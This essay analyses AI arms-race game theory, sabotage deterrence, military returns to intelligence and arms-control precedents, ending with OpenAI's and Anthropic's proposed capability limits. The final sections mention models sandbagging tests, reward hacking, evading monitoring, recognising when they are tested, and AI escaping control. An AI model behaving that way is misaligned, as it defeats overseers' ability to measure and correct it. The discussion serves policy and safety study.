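Several researchers have modelled a race in which the winner does get a decisive advantage. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest result. The first of two countries to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π, the AI does what its owner wants and is worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that does damage D to both countries. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

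leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The expected damage is the same for both, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. The country deploys first whenever

V > I/π

For a nuclear first strike, π is the probability of disarming the victim and D is the damage from retaliation. A country that holds its fire gets zero, because peace continues. It strikes only if

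V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

The table shows the two thresholds when I is 10 and π is 0.8. The last column adds to Tan's model a 10 percent chance that the loser of the AI race retaliates and does damage D to the winner.

| Damage (D) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AI first | Prize needed to deploy AI first if the loser may retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
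| 100 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 262.5 | 12.5 | 112.5 |

Suppose the prize is 25 and the damage is 100. Deploying first is then worth −10 and following is worth −20, so each country tries to deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so. At this level of damage, the same thing happens for any prize between 12.5 and 37.5. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible damage increases.

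The damage cancels out partly because Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys. If the other would wait too, waiting would be worth zero and the threshold for AI would be the same as the nuclear one. The damage also cancels out because Tan assumes that a country with AGI under its control would dominate its rival completely, leaving the rival no second strike. If the loser can retaliate, the possible damage raises the threshold again, as the last column shows. The model therefore cannot be evidence that AI would overcome nuclear deterrence, because it assumes this.

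The threat of nuclear retaliation would probably deter conquest better than it would deter a country from deploying AI. A country could deploy its AI and get rich without threatening anyone's survival, and its rival would probably not start a nuclear war over that. But a surviving nuclear force would let the loser keep its territory and government, and therefore a larger share of the prize. In Tan's full model, S is the loser's share, and the threshold for deploying first is I/((1 − 2S)π). Raising S from zero to a quarter doubles the threshold, and raising it to one half removes the incentive to go first.

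Tan also shows how a belief in one's own caution can make the race worse. If a country thinks its AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent, then with damage of 100, the smallest prize for which it will deploy falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If it puts the rival's chance at 70 percent, it will deploy even for no prize. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

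In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more hopeful about cooperation. In their model, it becomes more stable once countries think the costs of AGI exceed the advantage of getting it first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues let countries choose before the race starts, while countries in Tan's model are already racing and each expects the other to continue. Agreements should therefore be easier to reach early, before either side believes the other is about to finish.

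Katzke and Futerman think that the danger of war and loss of control makes the race a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. They assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their printed table gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. That contradicts their text, so they seem to have swapped the two numbers. With the numbers switched back, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. This threshold is low because they assume that racing is much worse than restraint.

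In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", preemptive strikes or repeated rounds makes the competition worse, even though the prospect of meeting again helps people to cooperate in many games. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

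### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) believe the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that bid aggressively for sole control of the most powerful AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major powers are already in this situation because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

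Despite its name, the threat differs from mutual assured destruction because sabotage is meant to stop the project from succeeding, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes an attacker after the attack. If sabotage worked, a country that was behind would need only enough spies, hackers and missiles to disable its rival's data centres, without having to match the rival's AI. That would give it a sufficiency point of its own. But the amount needed would keep changing, because ways into a rival's networks expire and the rival could guard its data centres better or build more of them.

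The saboteur also has to know when to act. Superintelligence might leave no visible trace, and Rehman thinks the start of rapid self-improvement would be hard to detect too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in Kreps and colleagues' volume that governments can estimate how much computing power a rival has, since large data centres are hard to hide. It is much harder to tell what the computers are doing. A government might therefore attack a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one until it was too late.

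It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear test is a distinct event, but AI companies train new models all the time and already use AI to speed up their research. If every such project counts as a bid for dominance, the threat applies to ordinary business and nobody will believe it. Brundage suggests agreeing on safety and security standards first, so that any threat of force would be tied to a clear violation. This would make the threat more credible, though governments able to agree on standards would also need it less.

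The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could start the war it was meant to prevent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They add that either might take the risk if it saw the other's AI improving explosively, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, notes that the state in the lead might also attack first to preserve its advantage.

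Nuclear deterrence therefore also limits the threat of sabotage. A country confident that its nuclear force would survive has little reason to bomb a rival's data centres, and the rival's own nuclear weapons give it a strong reason not to. A country that expects to lose its deterrent has much more to gain from an attack and less time to decide, so MAIM would face its hardest test when nuclear deterrence was already failing.

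Covert sabotage is more believable than bombing, but it mostly just delays the leader. A three-month delay could erase a three-month lead but would have little effect on a two-year one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A country can start on resilience without an agreement, by making its own nuclear forces harder to find and its command systems harder to hack.

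### What a surviving nuclear force protects

A nuclear force limits what a country can gain from an AI lead if enough warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets, if someone would be able and willing to order their use, and if the leading country believed all of this. The last condition could fail even if the others held, because a leader who trusted an overconfident AI might attack a force that could in fact retaliate.

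The protection a nuclear force gives also depends on the stakes, because the side that cares more will usually run more risk. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. North Korea would accept a very high risk to prevent an invasion, but few governments would accept as much over a tariff or a disputed reef. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on issues Russia considers vital.

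An AI lead could still bring large benefits. It could make a country richer, help it win a war against a state without nuclear weapons, and perhaps let it take territory that a nuclear rival would not risk destruction to defend. It might also make propaganda and subversion more effective, and a government cannot credibly threaten nuclear war over a propaganda campaign. Such a threat would be even less useful against an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

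Countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons have less protection than the ally itself. If a lead in AI gave China a clear conventional advantage around Taiwan, an American president would have to decide whether to risk nuclear war to defend the island, as earlier presidents did with West Berlin. Two countries that could not conquer each other could therefore still have good reason to improve their military AI.

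## Whether more intelligence stops paying in war

Military AI would have a sufficiency point if, beyond some level, more intelligence gained a country too little to be worth racing for. Economists ask how much output rises when one input, such as labour or capital, increases and the others stay the same, which they call the marginal return to that input. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what powerful AI could achieve, Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence. He gives the example of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes.

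### What intelligence cannot replace

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent unpredictability, human constraints and the laws of physics. He was writing mainly about medicine and economic growth, but armies face the same limits. They need munitions, factories to make them and energy to run the factories. Engineers have to test a new missile to find out why it fails, and each test takes time. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. A cabinet may take a week to decide whether to fight, no matter how quickly its analysts work.

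Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put the idea into a standard economic formula. A simplified version, with equal weights, is

Y = (½P^ρ + ½I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, P is physical inputs and I is intelligence. If ρ is below zero, the two inputs are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is between zero and one, they are substitutes. In the table, P stays at 1 while intelligence grows.

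| Intelligence | Output if complements (ρ = −1) | Output if substitutes (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |

If intelligence and other inputs are complements, output can never exceed 2. A country with ten times its rival's intelligence (100 against 10) then produces only 9 percent more, which gives it a 52 percent chance of winning in a simple ratio contest. If they are substitutes, the same lead gives the country seven times its rival's output.

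Kording and Marinescu think complements are the more realistic case. They point out that each additional researcher has contributed less to science, and that computers became vastly cheaper but raised economic growth only moderately. This evidence comes from human minds and older machines, so it is a weak guide to AI that is much better than any person.

Even if they are right, the ceiling is not a sufficiency point for the country as a whole. Doubling P raises the ceiling from 2 to 4, so two rivals that both had no further use for more intelligence would have good reason to compete over factories instead.

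### Tasks with a ceiling and tasks with an opponent

In some military tasks, the main obstacle is nature rather than an enemy. Suppose the best possible schedule for a fleet of supply trucks delivers 1,000 tonnes a day, and an army's software already manages 970. Better software could add at most 30 tonnes a day. Reading satellite images has a similar limit.

In a task against an opponent, what counts is the margin between the two sides. Chess players measure it with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The stronger player's expected score is

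E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the gap between the ratings and a draw counts as half a win. A 100-point gap gives an expected score of about 64 percent, and a 400-point gap gives about 91 percent. The result is the same whether the players are rated 1,100 and 1,000 or 2,800 and 2,700. If both improve by 500 points, neither does any better against the other, but a player who stopped improving while the other gained 500 would score only about 5 percent against a former equal.

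The formula illustrates a contest over margins, but it cannot show that war is one, because Elo designed the ratings so that the gap would predict the score. The formula also doesn't measure how much extra intelligence it takes to gain another 100 points, and that amount could rise steeply.

In some contests, there is also a point beyond which more intelligence doesn't help. In 2007 computer scientists proved that a game of draughts (checkers) ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. A program that never makes a mistake therefore cannot lose, even to an opponent of unlimited intelligence, and its owner has no reason to improve it. Such a limit is much less likely in war, because either side can introduce a weapon the other has never seen.

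An enemy can also turn a task that had no opponent into a contest. A supply schedule has a fixed optimum until the enemy starts bombing bridges, and then the planner has to guess which bridge the enemy will bomb next.

### When numbers beat quality

A country might have the better AI and still lose to a larger force. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much quality it takes to make up for a shortage of numbers. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the derivation. Let R and G be the numbers of units on the red and green sides, and let r and g be the number of enemy units that each red or green unit destroys in an hour. Then

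dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives

rR² − gG² = constant

If the constant is positive, only green can be wiped out, so red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because extra units fire more shots and spread the enemy's fire over more targets. Doubling numbers offsets a fourfold advantage in quality. In MacKay's example, the reds have twice as many units, but each green unit is three times as effective. The reds win, and half of them survive according to the formula.

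The table applies the law to 1,000 drones with better software than the enemy's.

| Quality advantage | Survivors against 1,000 enemy drones | Survivors against 2,000 enemy drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 302 | Loses |
| 2 times | 707 | Loses |
| 4 times | 866 | None on either side |
| 10 times | 949 | 775 |
| 100 times | 995 | 980 |

Against an equal number of drones, a 10 percent advantage in quality is enough to win. Returns diminish sharply beyond about a fourfold advantage, where further improvement saves few additional drones. But the enemy can raise that threshold by building more drones. If it adds another thousand, a fourfold advantage brings only mutual destruction.

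The Strategist's *Geek of the week* applies the square law to a RAND simulation of an air war over Taiwan. American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as Chinese ones, but China won many of the simulated wars. Chinese missiles had closed so many runways that on the first day China flew about 3.7 times as many sorties as the United States and Taiwan combined. Under the law, the defenders would have needed aircraft about 14 times as effective to make up for that. Keeping more runways open would have helped them more than better cockpit software.

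### How far to trust the square law

The law assumes that every unit can see and shoot at the enemy throughout the battle. If both sides fire blindly into an area, strength is proportional to numbers, not to their square, so twice the quality offsets half the numbers. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each worth 16 riflemen, facing 1,200 riflemen. At long range the machine-gunners win, because 1,600 is more than 1,200. At close range they lose even if half the riflemen die on the way, because 600 squared is 360,000 and 16 times 100 squared is 160,000.

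AI could therefore be more valuable for changing the conditions of battle than for its accuracy. An army that hid its drones well could force the enemy to fire blindly. It could also try to fight the enemy a piece at a time. If MacKay's greens fight the reds one half at a time, the greens win with nearly 60 percent of their force intact. Letting one operator control many drones adds numbers as well as quality.

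The law also fits real battles poorly. MacKay expects this, because armies seldom fight the continuous mêlée the law assumes. One analysis he cites, covering a range of battles, implies an exponent of about 0.7 instead of 2. At that value, a 62 percent advantage in quality would offset an enemy's two-to-one advantage in numbers, so quality would matter more than numbers. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that researchers have applied such models to battles from Iwo Jima to the war in Ukraine, and attributes the often unsatisfactory results to the uncertainty of combat. The square law is a good reason to doubt that better AI always beats more weapons, but it is too unreliable for calculating how much better the AI would have to be.

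### Force employment and the war in Ukraine

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that numbers and technology matter less than force employment, the tactics and doctrine an army uses. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, he traced the best methods to the last years of the First World War. Soldiers who spread out, use cover and coordinate infantry with artillery can survive weapons that would kill them in the open, so a new weapon is most valuable against an enemy that exposes itself. On this view, improving military AI would help a lot against a clumsy army but little against a skilled one.

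Ukraine is a hard test of Biddle's argument, because a cheap drone with a camera can follow a single soldier into a trench. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the trends in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural change in how wars are fought. The analyst Michael O'Hanlon makes a narrower claim, that drones have revolutionised the close fight. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* discusses his claim and stresses that this happened along a largely static front of 600 miles. Drones may be a poorer substitute for tanks and infantry in a war of movement.

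Force employment still seems to matter a great deal. The Atlantic Council's *The art of war is undergoing a technological revolution in Ukraine* says that attackers now have to disperse and camouflage themselves as much as possible, which is Biddle's advice taken to an extreme. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* finds that advantage increasingly depends on adaptability and on linking sensors, commanders and weapons quickly. Ferguson, who is much more impressed by AI than Biddle, lists four determinants of military power: drone factories, AI, the data to train it, and the political and organisational ability to use it, which he calls perhaps the most important.

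Mass production is just as prominent in the evidence. Ukraine made 4 million military drones in 2025 and planned 7 million for 2026, according to Small Wars Journal. Ferguson counts more than 800,000 successful Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025, roughly one for every five drones made that year. The comparison is crude, since some drones only watch and others fly many missions. But if it is about right, perfect guidance could have increased strikes at most fivefold, and any further increase would have needed more drones.

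The United States planned to raise its production of military drones to 300,000 by 2027. Even if every one of them hit a target, the total would be less than half the number of strikes Ukraine made in 2025 with much less advanced AI than American companies have.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects the production of cheap, precise weapons to accelerate. He cites Jevons's paradox, in which people use more of something in total when it becomes more efficient, and the Red Queen effect, in which rivals have to keep improving just to stay level. Better AI could therefore increase demand for drones by making each one more worth buying. Ukraine's makers already release new versions within weeks in response to feedback from soldiers at the front, and neither side has found a level of drone software at which it could safely stop improving.

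### From a better model to military domination

In a later essay, Amodei wrote that a lead in AI could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States has to keep up with China but thinks Amodei left out most of the argument. Like Kahl, he argues that different countries could lead in different fields. He asks whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, can be deployed at scale, beats the other side's countermeasures and will outlast the next model release. He and Fearon both point out that a better model does not by itself supply factories or trained units.

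Amodei's own list of limits makes these questions harder to avoid, but complementarity gives him a partial answer, because it makes intelligence worth more to a country with more factories. In the formula with ρ at −1, raising intelligence from 1 to 10 adds 0.8 to the output of a country whose physical inputs are 1, and 2.0 to that of a country whose physical inputs are 2. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026, so a Chinese lead in military AI could be more dangerous than an equal American one. By the same reasoning, the United States might gain more from building drone factories than from extending its lead in models.

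Even an army that dominates the battlefield may not win the war. Most wars are limited, meaning governments commit only part of their resources. The United States had better technology than the Taliban in every respect and spent about $2.3 trillion in Afghanistan, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban took power. A more accurate targeting system would not have made Americans willing to stay for another twenty years. The threat of retaliation would also limit what a victorious army could demand of a nuclear-armed enemy.

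AI could loosen the political limit by putting fewer soldiers at risk. The Atlantic Council says that one Ukrainian soldier can now use AI to manage kilometres of the front instead of a few hundred metres, which reduces the need for mass mobilisation. A government that risked machines instead of soldiers might keep fighting much longer in a war that mattered little to its voters. It would still have to decide what to do with the territory it had taken, which, judging by Afghanistan, is often the harder problem.

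### AI that designs factories and weapons

The best reply to the argument from bottlenecks is that intelligence can remove many of them. Amodei expects other inputs to hold AI back at first, but he thinks intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". He offers gene editing as evidence that ideas are often scarcer than equipment. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes in general.

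Weapons makers may have overlooked ideas of the same kind. An AI might redesign a drone so that an existing factory could make ten times as many, or replace some test flights with accurate simulations. If it could also run robots that build more factories, P in the formula would grow along with I. Kording and Marinescu accept that their ceiling disappears if technology turns enough physical tasks into intellectual ones.

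The time available before a war starts matters most. Suppose that one country's AI lets it double its drone output every year, while its rival doubles output every three years. If they start level, the first makes four times as many drones as its rival after three years and about a hundred times as many after ten. If war began within months, both would fight mainly with the weapons they already had. Growth that fast would need a great deal of energy and raw material, and the rival would see the factories going up.

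Amodei does not expect the limits to disappear. He thinks AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because inputs other than intelligence will eventually limit it. His reply is persuasive for simple weapons and for competition that lasts a decade, but much weaker for submarines, which take many years to build, and for a crisis only months away. Even so, a government planning for the 2030s cannot rely on today's bottlenecks to make a rival's lead in AI harmless.

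### Defences that a better attacker cannot beat

A country would not need to match its rival's AI if its own defences were good enough that a more intelligent attacker gained little. This would be defensive sufficiency. Software is the most promising place to look for it, because a program with no exploitable flaws would be like a perfect draughts player, whom no opponent can beat, however intelligent.

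Engineers can already come close for small programs. In 2009 Australian researchers proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, so at the same rate a proof would take around 70,000 person-years, and probably more, because nobody designed Linux with proofs in mind.

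The main obstacle is therefore intellectual labour, which AI could supply cheaply. A proof also needs no munitions and few experiments, so the bottlenecks that limit AI in building weapons matter much less. There is also a limit to what more intelligence can add, because a rival's next model cannot make a correct proof wrong, although programmers have to extend the proof whenever they change the software.

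A proof that a program is correct holds only for the specification and assumptions behind it. In 2018 researchers showed that many common processors could leak secrets even when the programs running on them were correct. An attacker can also steal a password or trick an employee. Hospitals and power stations run old software that nobody will rewrite soon. A realistic goal would be to protect the most important systems with proofs and make the rest quick to repair.

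Defences against drones seem unlikely to reach the same point. An attacker who cannot outwit the defender's software can send more drones, so the defender still has to take their number into account. Ferguson argues that only AI could respond fast enough to an attack by 10,000 drones or hypersonic missiles. But if each interceptor can stop only one of them, a defender with 5,000 interceptors can stop at most half, however intelligent its software is.

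## Parity, ratios and equal ceilings

Two rivals that both want ever better AI could still agree to stop at the same point, as naval and nuclear powers have done with their weapons. They would need a unit that both could count, as earlier agreements counted ships or warheads, and a ratio between their totals that both would accept. Parity, meaning agreed equality in the chosen measure, is usually the easiest ratio to defend at home. The rivals would also have to check each other's totals and tolerate a little cheating, because inspections would not catch all of it.

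### Room for a little cheating

A sufficiency point makes small violations tolerable. Suppose two countries agree to hold 1,550 warheads each, and one secretly keeps another 300. If its rival has 600 warheads on submarines that nobody can find, then even with the hidden 300 against it, the rival could lose all its other warheads and still have more than the 400 McNamara thought adequate. In a simple ratio contest, the same cheating would raise the cheater's chance of winning from 50 to 54 percent, and every further hidden weapon would raise it more.

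Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued in 1988 that verification was effective if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The time available depends on how fast the cheater's advantage grows. In the table, two countries with equal AI agree to stop improving it, but one continues in secret. The figures show the cheater's chance of winning a ratio contest at the moment the other finds out.

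| Time before discovery | Cheater's AI doubles every year | Cheater's AI quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 54% | 59% |
| 1 year | 67% | 80% |
| 2 years | 80% | 94% |

At the slower rate, three months of undetected work gives about the same advantage as the 300 warheads would in a ratio contest. Even without a sufficiency point, a limit on AI could therefore survive some cheating, but only if inspectors detected it quickly.

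### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited weapons that had no sufficiency point. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted a 5:5:3 ratio in the tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), with 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites the treaty as a precedent for its draft agreement on AI, because the treaty set limits below what the navies already had and made them scrap dozens of ships.

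Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 percent of the American total because it believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, and at 60 percent, 1.67 times. Japan accepted 60 percent partly because the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made an attack across the ocean much harder.

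The treaty had no inspectors. But a battleship took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, so a rival would have had time to start building too. The limits on battleships lasted until the end of 1936, which suggests that states can limit a relative advantage if the weapon is big and slow to build.

The competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and the main navies were soon building them to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on totals. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Some navies cheated on size. Italy's Zara-class cruisers, for instance, displaced more than 11,000 tons. The treaties survived this cheating until Japan, which resented the ratio, demanded an equal ceiling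 and let the limits lapse when the others refused.

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished between quantitative arms races, in which rivals add more of the weapons they already have, and qualitative ones, in which they replace them with new kinds. He thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war, because the burden keeps growing, whereas a new weapon often lets both sides start again nearly level. Quantitative races are easier to limit, though, because a treaty can set a number of battleships but cannot list weapons that nobody has invented. The AI race is both quantitative and qualitative, because companies buy more chips and find better ways to use them.

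### From launchers to warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led to an agreement in May 1972 that froze missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 2,350 launchers and the United States with 1,710. President Nixon could accept this because the agreement did not count bombers or warheads, and the United States had more of both. The difference in launchers hardly mattered for retaliation, since both countries could deliver far more than 400 warheads.

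Many in Congress disliked the unequal totals anyway. In an amendment, Senator Henry Jackson asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The amendment made parity a political requirement two years before Schlesinger called for essential equivalence.

In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings. Each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers combined, and could put multiple warheads on up to 1,320 of its missiles. These limits were close to what the two countries already had or planned, and they didn't restrict the number of warheads on each missile. With three warheads each, 1,320 missiles carry 3,960 warheads, and with ten each they carry 13,200. Equal ceilings could therefore permit very unequal arsenals, and both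 arsenals grew by thousands of warheads under them.

Later treaties counted warheads. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The American State Department reported in early 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024. The report caused little alarm, as one would expect if both sides had more than enough warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

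The nuclear treaties therefore left more room for error than the naval ones. Politicians argued fiercely about equality, but a mistake in the ratio or a few hidden warheads could not destroy either country's ability to retaliate.

### What inspectors could count

Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. To distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for determining what an AI model might do.

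Chips are the most promising unit to count, since they are expensive and a few factories make them. But a chip does not do a fixed amount of damage, and its owner can use it to run hospital software or to train a military model.

Inspectors could instead count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. This gives a single number for each model, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If so, a ceiling that was right when negotiations began would be about 16 times too high after two and a half years, the time it took to negotiate SALT I.

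This problem has already arisen in California and New York, which define the most advanced models partly by whether their training took more than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, often far fewer. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world.

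Test scores come closer to what governments care about. A common approach combines many tests into one index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes scores scaled so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These two numbers are set by convention, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water in Celsius, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. A treaty could set a maximum score, but a ratio of 5:3 between two countries' scores would mean nothing. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests.

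### OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction error

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested another unit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. AI companies first train a model to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The prediction error, or loss, is

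loss = −average of ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5. At 50 percent, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. One possible condition for crossing them was a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Perplexity is attractive because it covers general ability with a single number, does not top out as tests do, and might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

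OpenAI also published its own scores. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the most recent models score below 0.8. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, which OpenAI may reach after only one or two more steps the size of the gap between those two models. He did not say where the first limit should be.

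Scores from different companies are hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's software cuts text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the error per piece. Suppose two equally good models each make a total error of 400 on the same passage. If one company cuts it into 500 pieces and the other into 600, their scores are 0.8 and 0.67, and a limit that forbids scores below 0.7 would stop only the second model. Companies could fix this by measuring the error per character on the same text, if none of them had trained on it.

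A more basic objection is that companies now get much of their progress from later training. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have missed most of the company's progress in that time.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders made the proposal company policy. The company's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI still did not name a first limit, say who would check compliance or propose a penalty. The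 proposal was an offer to negotiate, and at that stage it lacked most of what had made the naval and nuclear limits work.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the loss figures for Anthropic's models and called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. The main reason is that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The table gives the figures reported by 机器之心 and Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, and the losses are comparable only within each company.

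| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but their scores on Epoch AI's scale rise by ten points, half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and allowed its o3, which scored 12 points higher.

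Kaplan also objects that companies could easily manipulate the measure. Small changes near the end of pretraining can make the loss look worse without making the finished product less capable. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a company would lose nothing by looking worse. Naval tonnage was harder to understate because a large ship is hard to hide.

He also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, much as the Washington treaty pushed navies towards cruisers. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated safety audits of four recent models, the one with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and the one with the strongest 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary,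 since the best-behaved model was also the most likely to realise it was being tested.

His figures are convincing evidence against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so the two agree more than their exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He argues that capability scores are harder to fake because a company that made its model look worse would either have a worse product or have to lie. This argument is good for companies but much weaker for a government with a secret military model and no customers.

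### Limits for control and limits for balance

OpenAI and Anthropic want these limits mainly to keep AI under human control. Such limits depend on how well people can monitor a model, and they would make sense even if only one country had AI. The 5:5:3 ratio was instead meant to balance states, so it depended on how their capabilities compared. Loss of human control was not a concern with battleships.

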